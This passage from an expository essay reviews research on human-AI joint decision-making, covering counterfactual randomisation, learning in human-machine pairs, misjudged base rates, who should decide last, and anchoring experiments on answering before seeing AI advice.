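The difficulty with the advisers' records is unobserved confounding. A confounder is a circumstance that affects both what a person decides and how things turn out, and it is unobserved if nobody has recorded it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary casino whose slot machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. A gambler walks up to one of them and either plays it or switches to the other. Sober gamblers tend to stay at a quiet machine and leave a blinking one, while drunk gamblers do the opposite, and none of them is aware of the habit. The casino's owners are, and they set the odds against it:

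| Gambler | Machine he walks up to | What he intends | Chance of winning if he does it | Chance of winning if he does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Quiet | Switch | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. State officials who assign people to machines at random find that staying and switching both win 30% of the time, the legal minimum. A learning algorithm that ignores the gambler's inclination also estimates 30% for both actions, and more data won't help it choose. But a gambler who notices what he is about to do and does the opposite wins 45% of the time. His intention carries information about the drink and the lights, although he isn't aware of their effect on him and the algorithm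 has no data on either.

Bareinboim and colleagues call their method for exploiting this counterfactual randomisation. It interrupts the person just before she acts and records what she was about to do. A random draw then picks the actual action, and the outcome goes into a table with one cell for each combination of intended and actual action. After enough trials, the rule is to take the action with the best average outcome for the present intention:

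$$x^*(x') = \arg\max_x \; E\left[\,Y_x \mid \text{intended action} = x'\,\right],$$

where $Y_x$ is the outcome if the action is $x$. An ordinary randomised trial averages over the intentions and so loses the information in them.

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated the casino with a standard learning algorithm, which tries the actions and gradually favours the better one, and with a version that keeps a separate tally for each of the gambler's possible intentions. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 trials each. The standard algorithm did no better than a coin toss, and its losses grew steadily. The other version learned to go against the gambler's intention. They found the same pattern in a simulated shop where a manager repeatedly decides whether to restock. Following the manager's intention there earned an average reward of 0.1 per decision, and going against it earned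 0.9.

Both environments are extreme because the person's first inclination is nearly always bad. An experienced inspector's intended action should usually be right, and the procedure would then learn to follow it. A theorem shows that, in more ordinary cases too, the best rule that uses the intention is never worse than the best rule that ignores it. The two are equally good if there is no unobserved confounding, meaning that the results of each action don't depend on what the person was going to do, given the machine's inputs. In that case, the machine can act without asking the person.

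If they depend on it, a fully autonomous system may lose some performance. Bareinboim and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the system can consult the person only part of the time. Their example is a car that can ask its driver for input during at most 10% of the journey, and they give a method for planning when to ask.

The workshop doesn't need to randomise its verdicts, because dismantling a part shows whether it was faulty, whatever the inspector decided. Advisers and physicians never see how the same student or patient would have fared under a different choice, so the method would be more useful to them. But a random action could also do more harm in their work than in the workshop, which may limit the method to controlled studies. People may also state different intentions once they know they can be overruled.

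### Whether the pair can learn

In the casino, the algorithm acts last and needs to learn only what to do after each of two intentions. Learning is harder when the person acts last, as the inspector does. Bordt and von Luxburg model this as a bandit problem, in which a decider learns from the results of its own choices and never sees what the other choices would have brought. In every round of their version:

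1. The machine observes its data $x$ and makes a recommendation $r = f(x)$.
2. The person observes the recommendation and her own private information $z$, and takes an action $a = g(r, z)$.
3. Both see the action and a reward between 0 and 1, which they both want to maximise.

The machine has $N_1$ possible rules $f$ for turning data into recommendations, and the person has $N_2$ possible rules $g$ for acting on them. The aim is to find the pair of rules that works best together. The regret is the total reward lost by not using this pair from the start.

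Private information and opacity make it hard to find out what the person sees and what the machine senses. Opacity here means that neither party has information about what the other would have done in different circumstances. If an inspector scraps a part after a "faulty" label, the system can't determine whether she would also have scrapped it after a "sound" label.

If the person and the machine shared all their data and knew each other's possible rules, they could keep their regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions below $\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}$. The number of rules has little effect on this bound because it appears inside a logarithm. They learn from each result about every rule that would have led to the same action. With either private information or opacity, the machine can no longer work out which rules those are. In the worst case, it has to try its rules one by one, and regret grows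 at least in proportion to $\sqrt{TN_1}$, even if the person's way of responding never changes.

Bordt and von Luxburg also give a strategy that comes close to this limit. The person tells the machine which rule to use in each round and keeps track of the results, which guarantees a regret of at most $\sqrt{2TKN_1\ln(N_1N_2)}$. Suppose there are two actions, the person has 10 rules, and the pair wants to be sure of losing no more than 5 correct decisions in 100 on average. If the machine also has 10 rules, the formulas give about 7,400 cases when everything is shared and 74,000 when it isn't. If the machine has 100 rules, they give about 11,000 and 1.1 million. These figures are for the worst case, and a real pair may learn much faster.

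The pair can learn efficiently if there are few possible recommendations, such as "faulty" and "sound", and if which of the machine's rules is better doesn't depend on the rule the person follows. Bordt and von Luxburg call the second condition policy space independence. It holds if a fixed procedure assigns every case to one party, or if one party doesn't change its behaviour while the other learns. They suspect, but haven't proved, that learning remains hard when the machine recommends yes or no and the person is still learning when to overrule it.

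The model assumes both parties are perfectly rational, and no inspector could do the calculations the strategy requires. Even so, it supports the common practice of developing a handful of candidate systems from past data and testing which works best with people. It also suggests that the workshop shouldn't keep retraining its system while the inspector is still learning to interpret it.

### More inputs, or a person who asks

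If private information makes learning so difficult, perhaps the machine should have more inputs. The usual objection is that a person can find out the one fact that matters in a particular case. Iakovlev and Liang quote the surgeon Atul Gawande, who observes that a formula may predict well whether people will go to the cinema next week, but anyone who knows that a person is in bed with a broken leg will predict better than the formula.

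Iakovlev and Liang model this advantage by describing each patient with a list of yes-or-no facts. The doctor and the algorithm both have the standard facts, such as test results. The algorithm also has a large share of the other facts, always the same ones. The doctor has a smaller share but can choose different facts for each patient. The value of context is the most that the patient could gain from this choice, compared with an evaluation based on the standard facts alone. The model favors the doctor because it assumes that the conversation always brings out the facts that help the patient most.

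The main result is that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows. Suppose there are 20 non-standard facts and the doctor can learn two. She has 190 pairs to choose from, but choosing well makes little difference. Whichever pair she learns, 262,144 combinations of the other 18 facts are still possible, and her estimate is an average over all of them. Averages over so many possibilities differ very little from each other. As the list gets longer, the shrinking differences outweigh the growing number of choices.

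A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should therefore prefer the algorithm once there are enough facts. Under mild conditions, 14 are enough if the algorithm has 90% of the facts and the doctor has 10%. The human is the better choice for someone who dislikes risk and gains from a higher evaluation, such as a worker whose wage depends on it, because more information makes the evaluation more variable.

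The result depends on assumptions that exclude much of what makes people useful:

- The patient has no idea in advance which non-standard facts matter or in which direction.
- A longer list of facts doesn't make the patient's condition more predictable overall. (Iakovlev and Liang show that they can relax this one.)
- Both evaluators draw the correct conclusions from what they see.
- The doctor has no information that is unavailable to the algorithm in principle.

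The broken-leg example violates the first of these, since everyone knows how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema. Iakovlev and Liang accept such exceptions. For example, a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and telling the doctor can change the diagnosis considerably. The value of context can also stay high if only a few facts matter and the person can learn them all.

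This result is therefore compatible with the casino example, where the useful information is in nobody's data and reaches the algorithm only through the gambler's intention. If the inspector's advantage is that she checks different things for different parts, without knowing beforehand which will matter, the workshop would probably do better to give the system more inputs. If her advantage instead comes from reading notes about dropped parts, the workshop needs her, at least until someone enters the notes into the system.

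### Using private information without averaging it away

People with useful private information may still use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes "naive advice weighting", the habit of giving an algorithm's prediction the same weight every time, whether or not the person knows something the prediction doesn't reflect.

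Suppose the workshop's system predicts 100 returns next week and the inspector predicts 140. If she has heard about a product recall that will add 40 returns, and the system has no data on it, the right answer is 140. If she looked at the same sales figures as the system and misread them, the right answer is 100. With a constant weight of one half on the system's prediction, she will say 120 and be wrong by 20 in both cases, and no other constant weight gets both right.

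In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They followed it too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced the error by 25%, presumably because this made it easier to see what the algorithm was missing. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information. This reduced the error by 34%.

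A designer can apply this last idea through the question people are asked. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The inspector would answer "add 40" in the week of the recall and "add nothing" in the other week. Her own forecast would also include her errors in interpreting the sales figures, a task the system does better. The paper proves in simplified models that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because people's judgments contain random error.

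Guo and colleagues also developed a display for cases where the machine has information that the person lacks, rather than the other way around. The display, ILIV-SHAP, builds on SHAP, a common method that shows how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. ILIV-SHAP highlights the features that give the prediction information missing from people's own judgments.

They tested it with 421 people who estimated house prices alone and then again with an AI's help. Two of the six features had meaningless labels, so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people understood, and the two were about equally accurate. With the six-feature AI, the highlights together with ordinary SHAP values reduced people's average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for SHAP values alone and 6.0 for no explanation. With the four-feature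 AI, which had less to add to what people knew, the highlights reduced the error by 5.3 points, less than the average reduction of 6.0 across all of that AI's displays.

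## Allowing for misjudged base rates

An inspector who examines every part well can still misjudge the base rate. If nobody has told her that 70% of returned parts are faulty, she has to guess the rate from the parts she remembers. Jurors have the same difficulty. Rhim and Goyal (2012), in *Social Teaching*, cite a study in which defendants who wore glasses looked more intelligent and received fewer guilty verdicts. They suggest that jurors can't know how likely a defendant was to be guilty before they consider the evidence, so they rely on impressions.

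Suppose the inspector ignores the base rate and acts as if half the parts were sound. Working alone, she would have an expected cost of 0.309, which is worse than scrapping everything. The system's label lowers this to 0.228, because the system's threshold reflects the true base rate and she partly follows its labels.

### Two private beliefs

In Seo and colleagues' model, the first decider acts on a belief $q_1$ about the base rate and the second on a belief $q_2$, and either belief may differ from the true base rate $p_0$. Each decider minimises the expected cost calculated from its own belief, and neither adjusts its decisions to help the other. The second decider doesn't know the first's belief or noise level, and assumes that both match its own.

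She therefore interprets a label by asking how often she would have given it herself. After a "faulty" label, her odds that the part is sound become

$$\frac{q_F}{1-q_F} = \frac{q_2}{1-q_2}\cdot\frac{P(Y_2>\lambda_2(q_2)\mid H=0)}{P(Y_2>\lambda_2(q_2)\mid H=1)} ,$$

where $\lambda_2(q_2)$ is the threshold she would use alone. The first decider's real belief appears nowhere in this formula. It affects the result only by changing how often she sees each label.

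Seo and colleagues found that the pair's expected cost is lowest, at 0.2186, when the first decider believes the base rate is 0.38 and the second believes it is 0.23. The expected cost is higher, at the 0.2214 calculated earlier, when both believe the true base rate of 0.30.

In the workshop, a system set for a base rate of 0.38 has a threshold of 0.01, so it flags 50% of the sound parts and 84% of the faulty ones. An inspector who believes the base rate is 0.23 thinks the system's threshold is −0.71 and it flags 76% of the sound parts and 96% of the faulty ones. She is wrong about both the base rate and the system, and sets her own thresholds at −0.94 when the system reports "faulty" and 0.99 when it reports "sound". Together they scrap 49.1% of the sound parts and miss 10.2% of the faulty ones, compared with 53.6% and 8.7% when both use the true base rate.

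### The condition for the best beliefs

The system's best threshold, as calculated earlier, depends on the extra false alarms that a flag causes, $a_F-a_S$, and the misses that it prevents, $m_S-m_F$. For a part whose reading is exactly at that threshold, the two effects, weighted by their costs and probabilities, cancel out. Theorem 4 in Seo and colleagues' paper translates the threshold into the belief that would lead a self-interested decider to choose it:

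$$\frac{q_1^*}{1-q_1^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{a_F-a_S}{m_S-m_F} .$$

With the inspector's belief at 0.23, the extra false alarms come to 0.665 and the prevented misses to 0.470. Their ratio is 1.41, which raises the odds from 0.429 to 0.606 and the belief from 0.30 to 0.38. The right-hand side of the condition doesn't depend on $q_1$, so a designer can use the condition to find the system's best setting whatever the person believes. If the inspector believes the true 0.30, for example, the system's best belief is 0.35.

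Theorem 5 describes the general pattern when the noise is normally distributed. It compares the beliefs with a neutral point, $c_{01}/(c_{01}+c_{10})$, which is one half when both errors cost the same and three quarters when a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. At that base rate a decider working alone would put the threshold at 0.5 and make both kinds of error equally often. The theorem has two parts:

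- The first decider's best belief is above the base rate exactly when the second's best belief is below the neutral point, and the other way round.
- Both best beliefs equal the true base rate only if the base rate is itself at the neutral point, or is 0 or 1.

Rhim and Goyal had already reached this conclusion for two equally noisy deciders, but their argument relied on an inequality they had checked only numerically. Seo and colleagues gave a proof that also covers unequal noise.

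### Why the two beliefs suit each other

A belief of 0.38 is open-minded, because it gives the rarer answer, "sound", more weight than it deserves. A system with this belief is less accurate when it works alone, with an expected cost of 0.262 instead of 0.253. Rhim and Goyal describe this as a trade-off between being right and being informative. A label reduces the system's reading to one of two values, and if the system's belief is extreme, the label reflects the belief more than the reading. The open-minded system labels about 26% of parts "sound" instead of 17%, so the inspector gets the more surprising label more often.

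The belief of 0.23 is closed-minded, and it compensates for a misunderstanding. An inspector whose belief is 0.30 assumes that the system uses the same value and so labels a part "sound" only on strong evidence. She thinks that label is 4.1 times as likely for a sound part as for a faulty one, but the true ratio is now 3.1. She also underestimates how strongly a "faulty" label indicates a fault. Both mistakes make her too reluctant to scrap parts. Her thresholds are −0.71 and 1.06, and the right ones for this system are −0.87 and 0.79.

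Lowering her belief to 0.23 moves both thresholds down, to −0.94 and 0.99. The first is now slightly too low and the second is still too high. A single wrong belief can't correct both thresholds, so the inspector would do better if she knew how the system really behaves.

The same pattern appears in a chain of three equally noisy deciders, where the first two should be open-minded and the last closed-minded.

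### A second decider with much less noise

If the first decider has the less noisy signal, little changes, because the second doesn't know that the first's signal is better. The pattern can reverse if the second decider's signal is much less noisy. Seo and colleagues illustrate this reversal with noise variances of 1 for the first decider and 0.25 for the second.

Suppose the inspector gets a microscope that halves the standard deviation of her noise, while the system stays the same. Working alone with a correct belief, she now has an expected cost of 0.1388. She assumes that the system's signal is as sharp as hers, so she thinks it wrongly flags only 28% of the sound parts, when it actually flags 64% of them. She therefore gives its flags far too much weight, and her expected cost with the system is 0.1391, very slightly higher than without it.

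The best beliefs are now about 0.24 for the system and 0.74 for her. She has to believe, wrongly, that most returned parts are sound, or she would follow too many false flags. These beliefs lower the cost to 0.1337. With these noise levels, the second decider's best belief is on the opposite side of one half from the true base rate whenever that rate is between about 0.20 and 0.80. For rarer or more common faults, the second decider should still be open-minded, but less so.

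Telling an inspector with the microscope the true base rate and the system's real error rates lowers her expected cost to 0.1263, even if nobody adjusts the system. Giving her the best false beliefs achieves less than half of that improvement.

### What disclosure does to the result

The surprising result therefore depends on withholding information from the second decider. The table covers the original workshop, where both deciders are equally noisy, and shows the effects of the two beliefs separately from the effect of disclosure.

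| System's belief | Inspector's belief | Does she know the system's error rates? | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | No, but her assumption is correct | 0.2214 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | No | 0.2228 |
| 0.38 | 0.30 | No | 0.2199 |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | No | 0.2186 |
| 0.38 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.2177 |
| 0.42 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.2174 |

The best pair of wrong beliefs lowers the cost by about 0.3% compared with both beliefs being correct. Changing only the system's belief to 0.38 achieves about half of this reduction. Changing only the inspector's belief to 0.23 raises the cost, because her mistake then has nothing to compensate for. If the system keeps its belief of 0.38 and the inspector learns the true base rate and the system's error rates, the cost falls to 0.2177, lower than any combination of beliefs can achieve without disclosure.

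In the last row, the inspector is fully informed, but the system should still act as if about 42% of parts were sound, which is the same adjustment as raising its threshold to 0.16. The first decider should still be open-minded, but there is no longer any reason for the second to misjudge the base rate.

Giving a person a useful false belief also has practical drawbacks. Whoever chooses the belief has to know the true base rate, and could tell her that instead. The false belief would also affect decisions she makes without the system. On a day when the sensor is broken, the inspector who believes 0.23 has an expected cost of 0.259 instead of 0.253. For a workshop with good records, the sensible policy is to adjust the system for the pair and give the inspector the base rate and the system's error rates.

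Disclosure has limits, however. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) studies an endless chain of self-interested deciders. It proves, for a broad class of signals, that if the expected number of wrong decisions is infinite without disclosure, disclosure alone can't make it finite.

### Do people distort base rates in the right way?

An engineer can set a system's belief to 0.38, but people come with beliefs of their own. Seo and colleagues model these with the Prelec weighting function, which comes from cumulative prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between risky options. The function turns a true probability $p$ into the weight that a person gives it:

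$$w(p) = \exp\left(-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve. Values below 1 inflate small probabilities and shrink large ones, which produces open-minded beliefs, and values above 1 do the opposite. $\beta$ sets where the curve crosses the true probability. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.86$, the curve crosses at about one half. A person with these values treats a probability of 0.05 as 0.19, 0.30 as 0.38 and 0.90 as 0.80, so she would have exactly the belief that the first decider in the workshop needs.

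Seo and colleagues fitted Prelec curves to the best beliefs and calculated the most the pair loses, across all base rates, by using the fitted curves instead. When the first decider has slightly less noise, the pair loses at most 0.0009 with the fitted curves and up to 0.0039 with correct beliefs, compared with the best beliefs. When the second has much less noise, the pair loses up to 0.0187 with the fitted curves and only 0.0060 with correct beliefs. A Prelec curve always rises and crosses the true probability only once between 0 and 1, so it can't follow the best beliefs when they reverse.

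Seo and colleagues go too far in concluding from the first comparison that people's natural biases are effective when the first decider has less noise. They fitted a separate curve for each decider, and the usual bias suits a person who decides first but is wrong for one who decides second. In the workshop, a second decider with the best belief of 0.23 would need an $\alpha$ of about 1.36. Studies of prospect theory usually find that people overweight small probabilities, which means an $\alpha$ below 1.

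The bias may also depend on how people learn the base rate. In a typical experiment on decisions from experience, described in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, each click on one of two on-screen buttons draws a payoff from an unknown distribution. The researchers compare these participants' choices with those of people who read the payoffs and probabilities. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) summarises the usual finding that people overweight rare outcomes when they read about them and underweight them when they learn from experience. An inspector who learns the base rate on the job might therefore be closed-minded after all.

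One reason people seem to underweight rare events is that they rely on small samples. If only 5% of parts were sound, an inspector who recalled the last ten would remember no sound parts about 60% of the time. *Experience and rationality under risk* also mentions recency, meaning that the latest outcomes have extra influence, and points out that the original research measured choices, not weighting functions. People can choose as if they underweight rare events even if their weighting function doesn't underweight them.

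All of this evidence comes from gambles. The inspector's task is closer to the one in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019), where 11 observers decided whether a tilted ellipse belonged to category A or category B and were told the right answer after every trial. The share of A's jumped without warning every 80 to 120 trials, to a value between 20% and 80%. In a second version of the task, observers showed their threshold directly by rotating a line before the ellipse appeared.

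The best simple description of their behaviour was a running estimate of the base rate, $\hat p$, averaged with one half:

$$q = w\hat p + (1-w)\tfrac12 .$$

Here $w$, the weight on the running estimate, averaged 0.58 in the first version of the task and 0.74 in the second. If the running estimate were a correct 0.30, the observers would have acted on beliefs of 0.38 and 0.35, which are open-minded. A more complicated model fitted equally well, but it too included a pull towards equal probabilities.

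The influence of past trials on the running estimate faded over about four to seven trials, although the true base rate stayed the same for about 100. With the average values from the first version of the task, a person's belief would vary around 0.38 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, even if the base rate never changed. The model of Seo and colleagues doesn't allow for this variation because it fixes each decider's belief.

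A larger study, *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, also found that people move their thresholds less than they should. This happened in all five conditions, each with about 200 people. An open-minded belief about the base rate would produce this behaviour, but so would knowing the base rate and not using it enough.

This is a disadvantage for a person who goes second. If the inspector acts on a belief of 0.38 and the system on the true 0.30, the expected cost is 0.2228. Giving the system the supposedly ideal belief of 0.38 makes the inspector's assumption about its error rates correct, but raises the cost to 0.2238. Under the condition in Theorem 4, the best system belief for this inspector is 0.33, which gives a cost of 0.2221. A designer therefore has to measure the person's thresholds before adjusting the system, because an adjustment that suits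 a closed-minded inspector can increase the expected cost with an open-minded one.

Telling people the base rate helps. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports two experiments, with 43 and 39 people, on detecting faint touches. Participants learned the probability of a touch before each block of 12 trials in one experiment and before every trial in the other. In both, they reported touches more readily when the probability was higher. But there is evidence that people adjust too little, so an inspector who hears "30% sound" may still act on a figure closer to one half.

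### Where the distortion enters

Seo and colleagues assume that people distort only the base rate and then calculate correctly. *Towards the Design of Prospect-Theory based Human Decision Rules for Hypothesis Testing* (Nadendla, Brahma and Varshney, 2016) applies the distortion later in the process. In its model, people distort both the probability and the cost of each combination of answer and truth, such as "the part is sound and I scrap it".

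This can change behaviour completely. One type of decider in their model, an "optimist" who overweights all probabilities and regards every outcome as a loss, ignores the evidence and always gives the same answer, so no label from a system could help them.

Gezici and Varshney (2018), in *On the Optimality of Likelihood Ratio Test*, use the same approach and show that the best rule for a distorting decider may not be a single threshold. In one of their examples, with two equally likely hypotheses, the best threshold gives a perceived cost of 0.286. The decider can reduce this to 0.255 by choosing at random between two rules. With 63% probability, she answers yes to readings above 0.45. Otherwise, she answers yes only to readings below −0.45, even though these are evidence for no.

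It is hard to imagine an inspector doing this, and Gezici and Varshney accept that people may not follow the optimal rules exactly. Their example also uses an unusual distortion, which shrinks small probabilities instead of inflating them. But it shows that the results about open and closed minds depend on the assumption that people distort only the base rate. In the experiments on perception, people moved their thresholds too little, which is at least compatible with that assumption.

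### Several first deciders

A workshop might have two sensor systems that judge each part separately and an inspector who sees both labels. Seo, Raman and Varshney (2021) study this arrangement, called a star network, in *Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs*. Several local deciders answer without seeing each other's answers, and a final decider combines their answers with a private signal. As in the chain, everyone assumes the others share their belief.

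With two local deciders, equal noise and a true base rate of 0.30, expected loss is lowest when each local decider believes the rate is 0.396 and the final decider believes it is 0.737. The final decider's belief is "contrarian" because it treats the rarer answer as the more common one. These beliefs give an expected loss of 0.1918, compared with 0.1976 when everyone believes the true rate. But if the final decider is contrarian while the local deciders believe the true rate, the loss rises to 0.2039, which is worse than if everyone believed the true rate.

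The local deciders' best beliefs are open-minded and close to a Prelec curve with the usual human shape. Replacing them with the fitted curve adds at most about 0.0015 to the cost. This supports the idea that human biases can be useful more strongly than the results for the chain do, because here the people go first and an engineer can set the final decider's belief to anything, as when volunteers label photographs for a program.

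As the number of local deciders grows, the best beliefs all approach the neutral point, whatever the base rate. With equal costs, everyone can then act as if both answers were equally likely. Each additional decider eventually reduces the expected cost by about 8%, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from many labels outweighs any starting belief, so an organiser with enough labellers doesn't need to know the base rate.

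For small groups, the paper suggests misinforming people about the base rate, for instance by giving crowdworkers biased training data. The objection to deception in the two-person workshop applies here too. If the two local deciders keep their belief of 0.396 but the final decider knows the true base rate and their error rates, the cost is 0.1914, slightly lower than with the contrarian belief.

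According to the paper, the final decider may not have this information because a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and one yes-or-no answer reveals very little about it. The final decider would need many answers from each person, which isn't possible when the labels are anonymous. The workshop's inspector is in a better position, because she receives hundreds of labels from the same system and can compare them with what was found when the parts were dismantled.

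### Who should choose the adviser

A person who misjudges the base rate may also choose the wrong system to advise her. Suppose the workshop can buy a system with a belief of 0.30 or one with a belief of 0.38, and the inspector believes the base rate is 0.23. She should choose the second, which gives an expected cost of 0.2186, compared with 0.2228 for the first. If she compares them using her own belief, she will choose the first.

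Theorem 7 explains why. The choice matters only for parts on which the two systems give different labels and the label changes the inspector's decision. The systems disagree when the sensor's reading is between their thresholds, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_{1'}$, and the label decides the matter when her own reading is between her thresholds, $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_S$. The system with the lower belief has these parts scrapped and the other has them passed. The lower belief is better if and only if

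$$\frac{P(Y_1\in[\lambda_1,\lambda_{1'}],\;Y_2\in[\lambda_F,\lambda_S]\mid H=1)}{P(Y_1\in[\lambda_1,\lambda_{1'}],\;Y_2\in[\lambda_F,\lambda_S]\mid H=0)} \ge \frac{c_{10}\,p_0}{c_{01}(1-p_0)} .$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.365. The right-hand side is 0.429 with the true base rate, so the system with the higher belief is better. But the inspector uses 0.23 in place of the true base rate and gets 0.299, which reverses the answer.

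To put the same calculation in numbers of parts, the choice of system changes the outcome for about 52 of 1,000 returns. Of these, 28 are sound and 24 faulty, so passing them all is right slightly more often than scrapping them all. The inspector underestimates how common sound parts are. She expects 21 sound parts and 26 faulty ones, so she prefers the system that has them scrapped.

She would do no better if she could specify the system herself. If she applied the condition in Theorem 4 using her own belief, she would ask for a system with a belief of 0.30, almost exactly the one she wrongly prefers. Seo and colleagues found that, when noise is equal, a second decider whose belief is best for working with an adviser always chooses the wrong one of these two kinds of adviser.

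They report that she chooses correctly if she has less noise than the system, but this isn't true in the workshop. With the microscope and her best belief of 0.74, she should choose a system with a belief of 0.24 over one with 0.30. Since she thinks most parts are sound, she will choose the second, which raises the expected cost from 0.1337 to 0.1358.

Seo and colleagues conclude that the choice of adviser needs a "social planner" who knows the true base rate. In the workshop, this can be whoever keeps the records of dismantled parts. That person can also choose without the theory, by having the inspector work with each system on a batch of parts, then dismantling every part and comparing the costs of the errors. The batches must contain the usual mix of sound and faulty parts and be large, because the two systems differ by only about 4 errors in 1,000.

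## Choosing who decides first

So far, the workshop's system has labelled every part before the inspector decides. The workshop could instead let the system make the final decision after it receives the inspector's answer, or it could leave the final decision to the inspector but have her record an answer before she sees the label. People call both designs "human first", but choosing who makes the final decision is separate from choosing whether the decision-maker commits to an answer before seeing the other one.

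If an inspector made perfect use of the label, the order would matter only because it determines who makes the final decision. She would have the same evidence whether she saw the label before or after examining the part, and the expected cost would be 0.221 either way. If experiments find that the timing of advice makes a difference, it must be because people don't use advice perfectly.

### Who should have the last word

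The first decider passes on only a label, so the decider with less noise should usually decide last. The table shows this for the earlier case in which one decider has a microscope that halves the standard deviation of its noise. The figures are the same whether the inspector or the system has the microscope. The less noisy decider has an expected cost of 0.139 when it decides alone.

| What the last decider knows | Less noisy decider goes first | Less noisy decider goes last |
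|---|---|---|
| The true base rate, but not the first decider's noise | 0.152 | 0.139 |
| Neither, but both deciders hold the best false beliefs | 0.144 | 0.134 |
| The true base rate and the first decider's error rates | 0.133 | 0.126 |

If the noisier decider goes last without knowing how good the first decider's label is, it overrules that label too often. The pair then does worse than the better decider would alone.

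Seo and colleagues recommend the opposite order. They suggest that an AI that is less noisy than the human should advise, and the human should decide last. If the AI is noisier, they tentatively suggest that the human should go first and the AI should decide last. Their reason is that a last decider with a much sharper signal needs an unusual belief, which an engineer can give to a machine but people don't naturally hold. However, they don't directly compare the losses under the two orders.

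Suppose the inspector has the microscope and acts on an open-minded belief of 0.38. If she decides last without knowing the system's error rates, the best setting for the system gives a cost of 0.136. If the noisier system decides last and knows as little about her, the cost is at best 0.144, so the recommendation fails here under its own assumptions. If an engineer gives the system her real error rates, the cost falls to 0.134 and the recommendation narrowly holds. But telling her the base rate and the system's error rates, and letting her decide last, would lower the cost to 0.126.

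Suppose the system has the sharper signal and the inspector still believes 0.38. If the system goes first and she doesn't know how good it is, the cost is 0.158, worse than using the system alone. If she goes first and the system makes the final decision using her error rates, the cost is 0.124. This agrees with a remark by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted by Seo and colleagues, that people and machines can work together if the machine has the last word. Where a person must make the final decision, she needs to know how accurate the system is.

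### When the second decider builds on the first one's work

In the workshop, both deciders judge the same part. In many other tasks, the second party continues what the first has started, as when an analyst chooses the variables for a forecast and a program fits the model. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, simulate such tasks as a series of small decisions, each good or bad. An agent's next decision is good if good decisions make up at least half the total weight of those it remembers. The simulated human gives recent decisions more weight, while the simulated AI weights them all equally. The second agent's starting memory consists of some of the first agent's decisions.

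The AI therefore tends to continue whatever it inherits, good or bad, while the human soon moves away from it. Across 1,000 runs of each setting, payoffs were highest when an AI followed a human who had started well. When the AI went first, the payoff fell as the human inherited more of its decisions, and it fell markedly once the human inherited more than about twice as many decisions as the AI looked back on at each step. If a human had started badly, an AI that decided at random did better than one that built on the human's work.

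Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that their main result follows closely from the rule they gave the AI. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, because it selects human-first runs that began well but apparently doesn't do the same for AI-first runs. Neither agent has any evidence about a case, so the model can't be used to decide who should judge a returned part first. It is more relevant to drafting or analysis, where it gives a reason for a strong expert to start and for a weak one not to.

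### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Most designers let a person make the final decision, so they must choose when to show her the AI's answer. The main concern is anchoring, the tendency of an initial answer to influence later judgments. She may anchor on the AI's answer if she sees it at the start, or on her own if she answers first.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran an early test of decision order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and reported which of 33 findings were present. One group saw the AI's estimates together with the image, and the other gave provisional answers before seeing the estimates and could then revise them.

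The radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The other group agreed more with the AI, which was more accurate than the radiologists, but this brought only marginal gains because they followed its errors too. Anchoring on the AI was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings. Answering first didn't take longer, but those who did found the AI less useful.

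*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) examined the effects of good and bad advice separately. The experiment randomised 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university into three groups, and 218 remained in the main analysis. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation and answered again. Another saw the recommendation from the start, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. In one scenario, a student seldom spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

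| Share of correct answers | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw the AI's advice before answering did worse than those without AI, and they copied both the wrong plan and the wrong reason in 47% of cases. Trainees who answered first copied both in 26% of cases, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the group without AI. When the advice was correct, the order made no significant difference.

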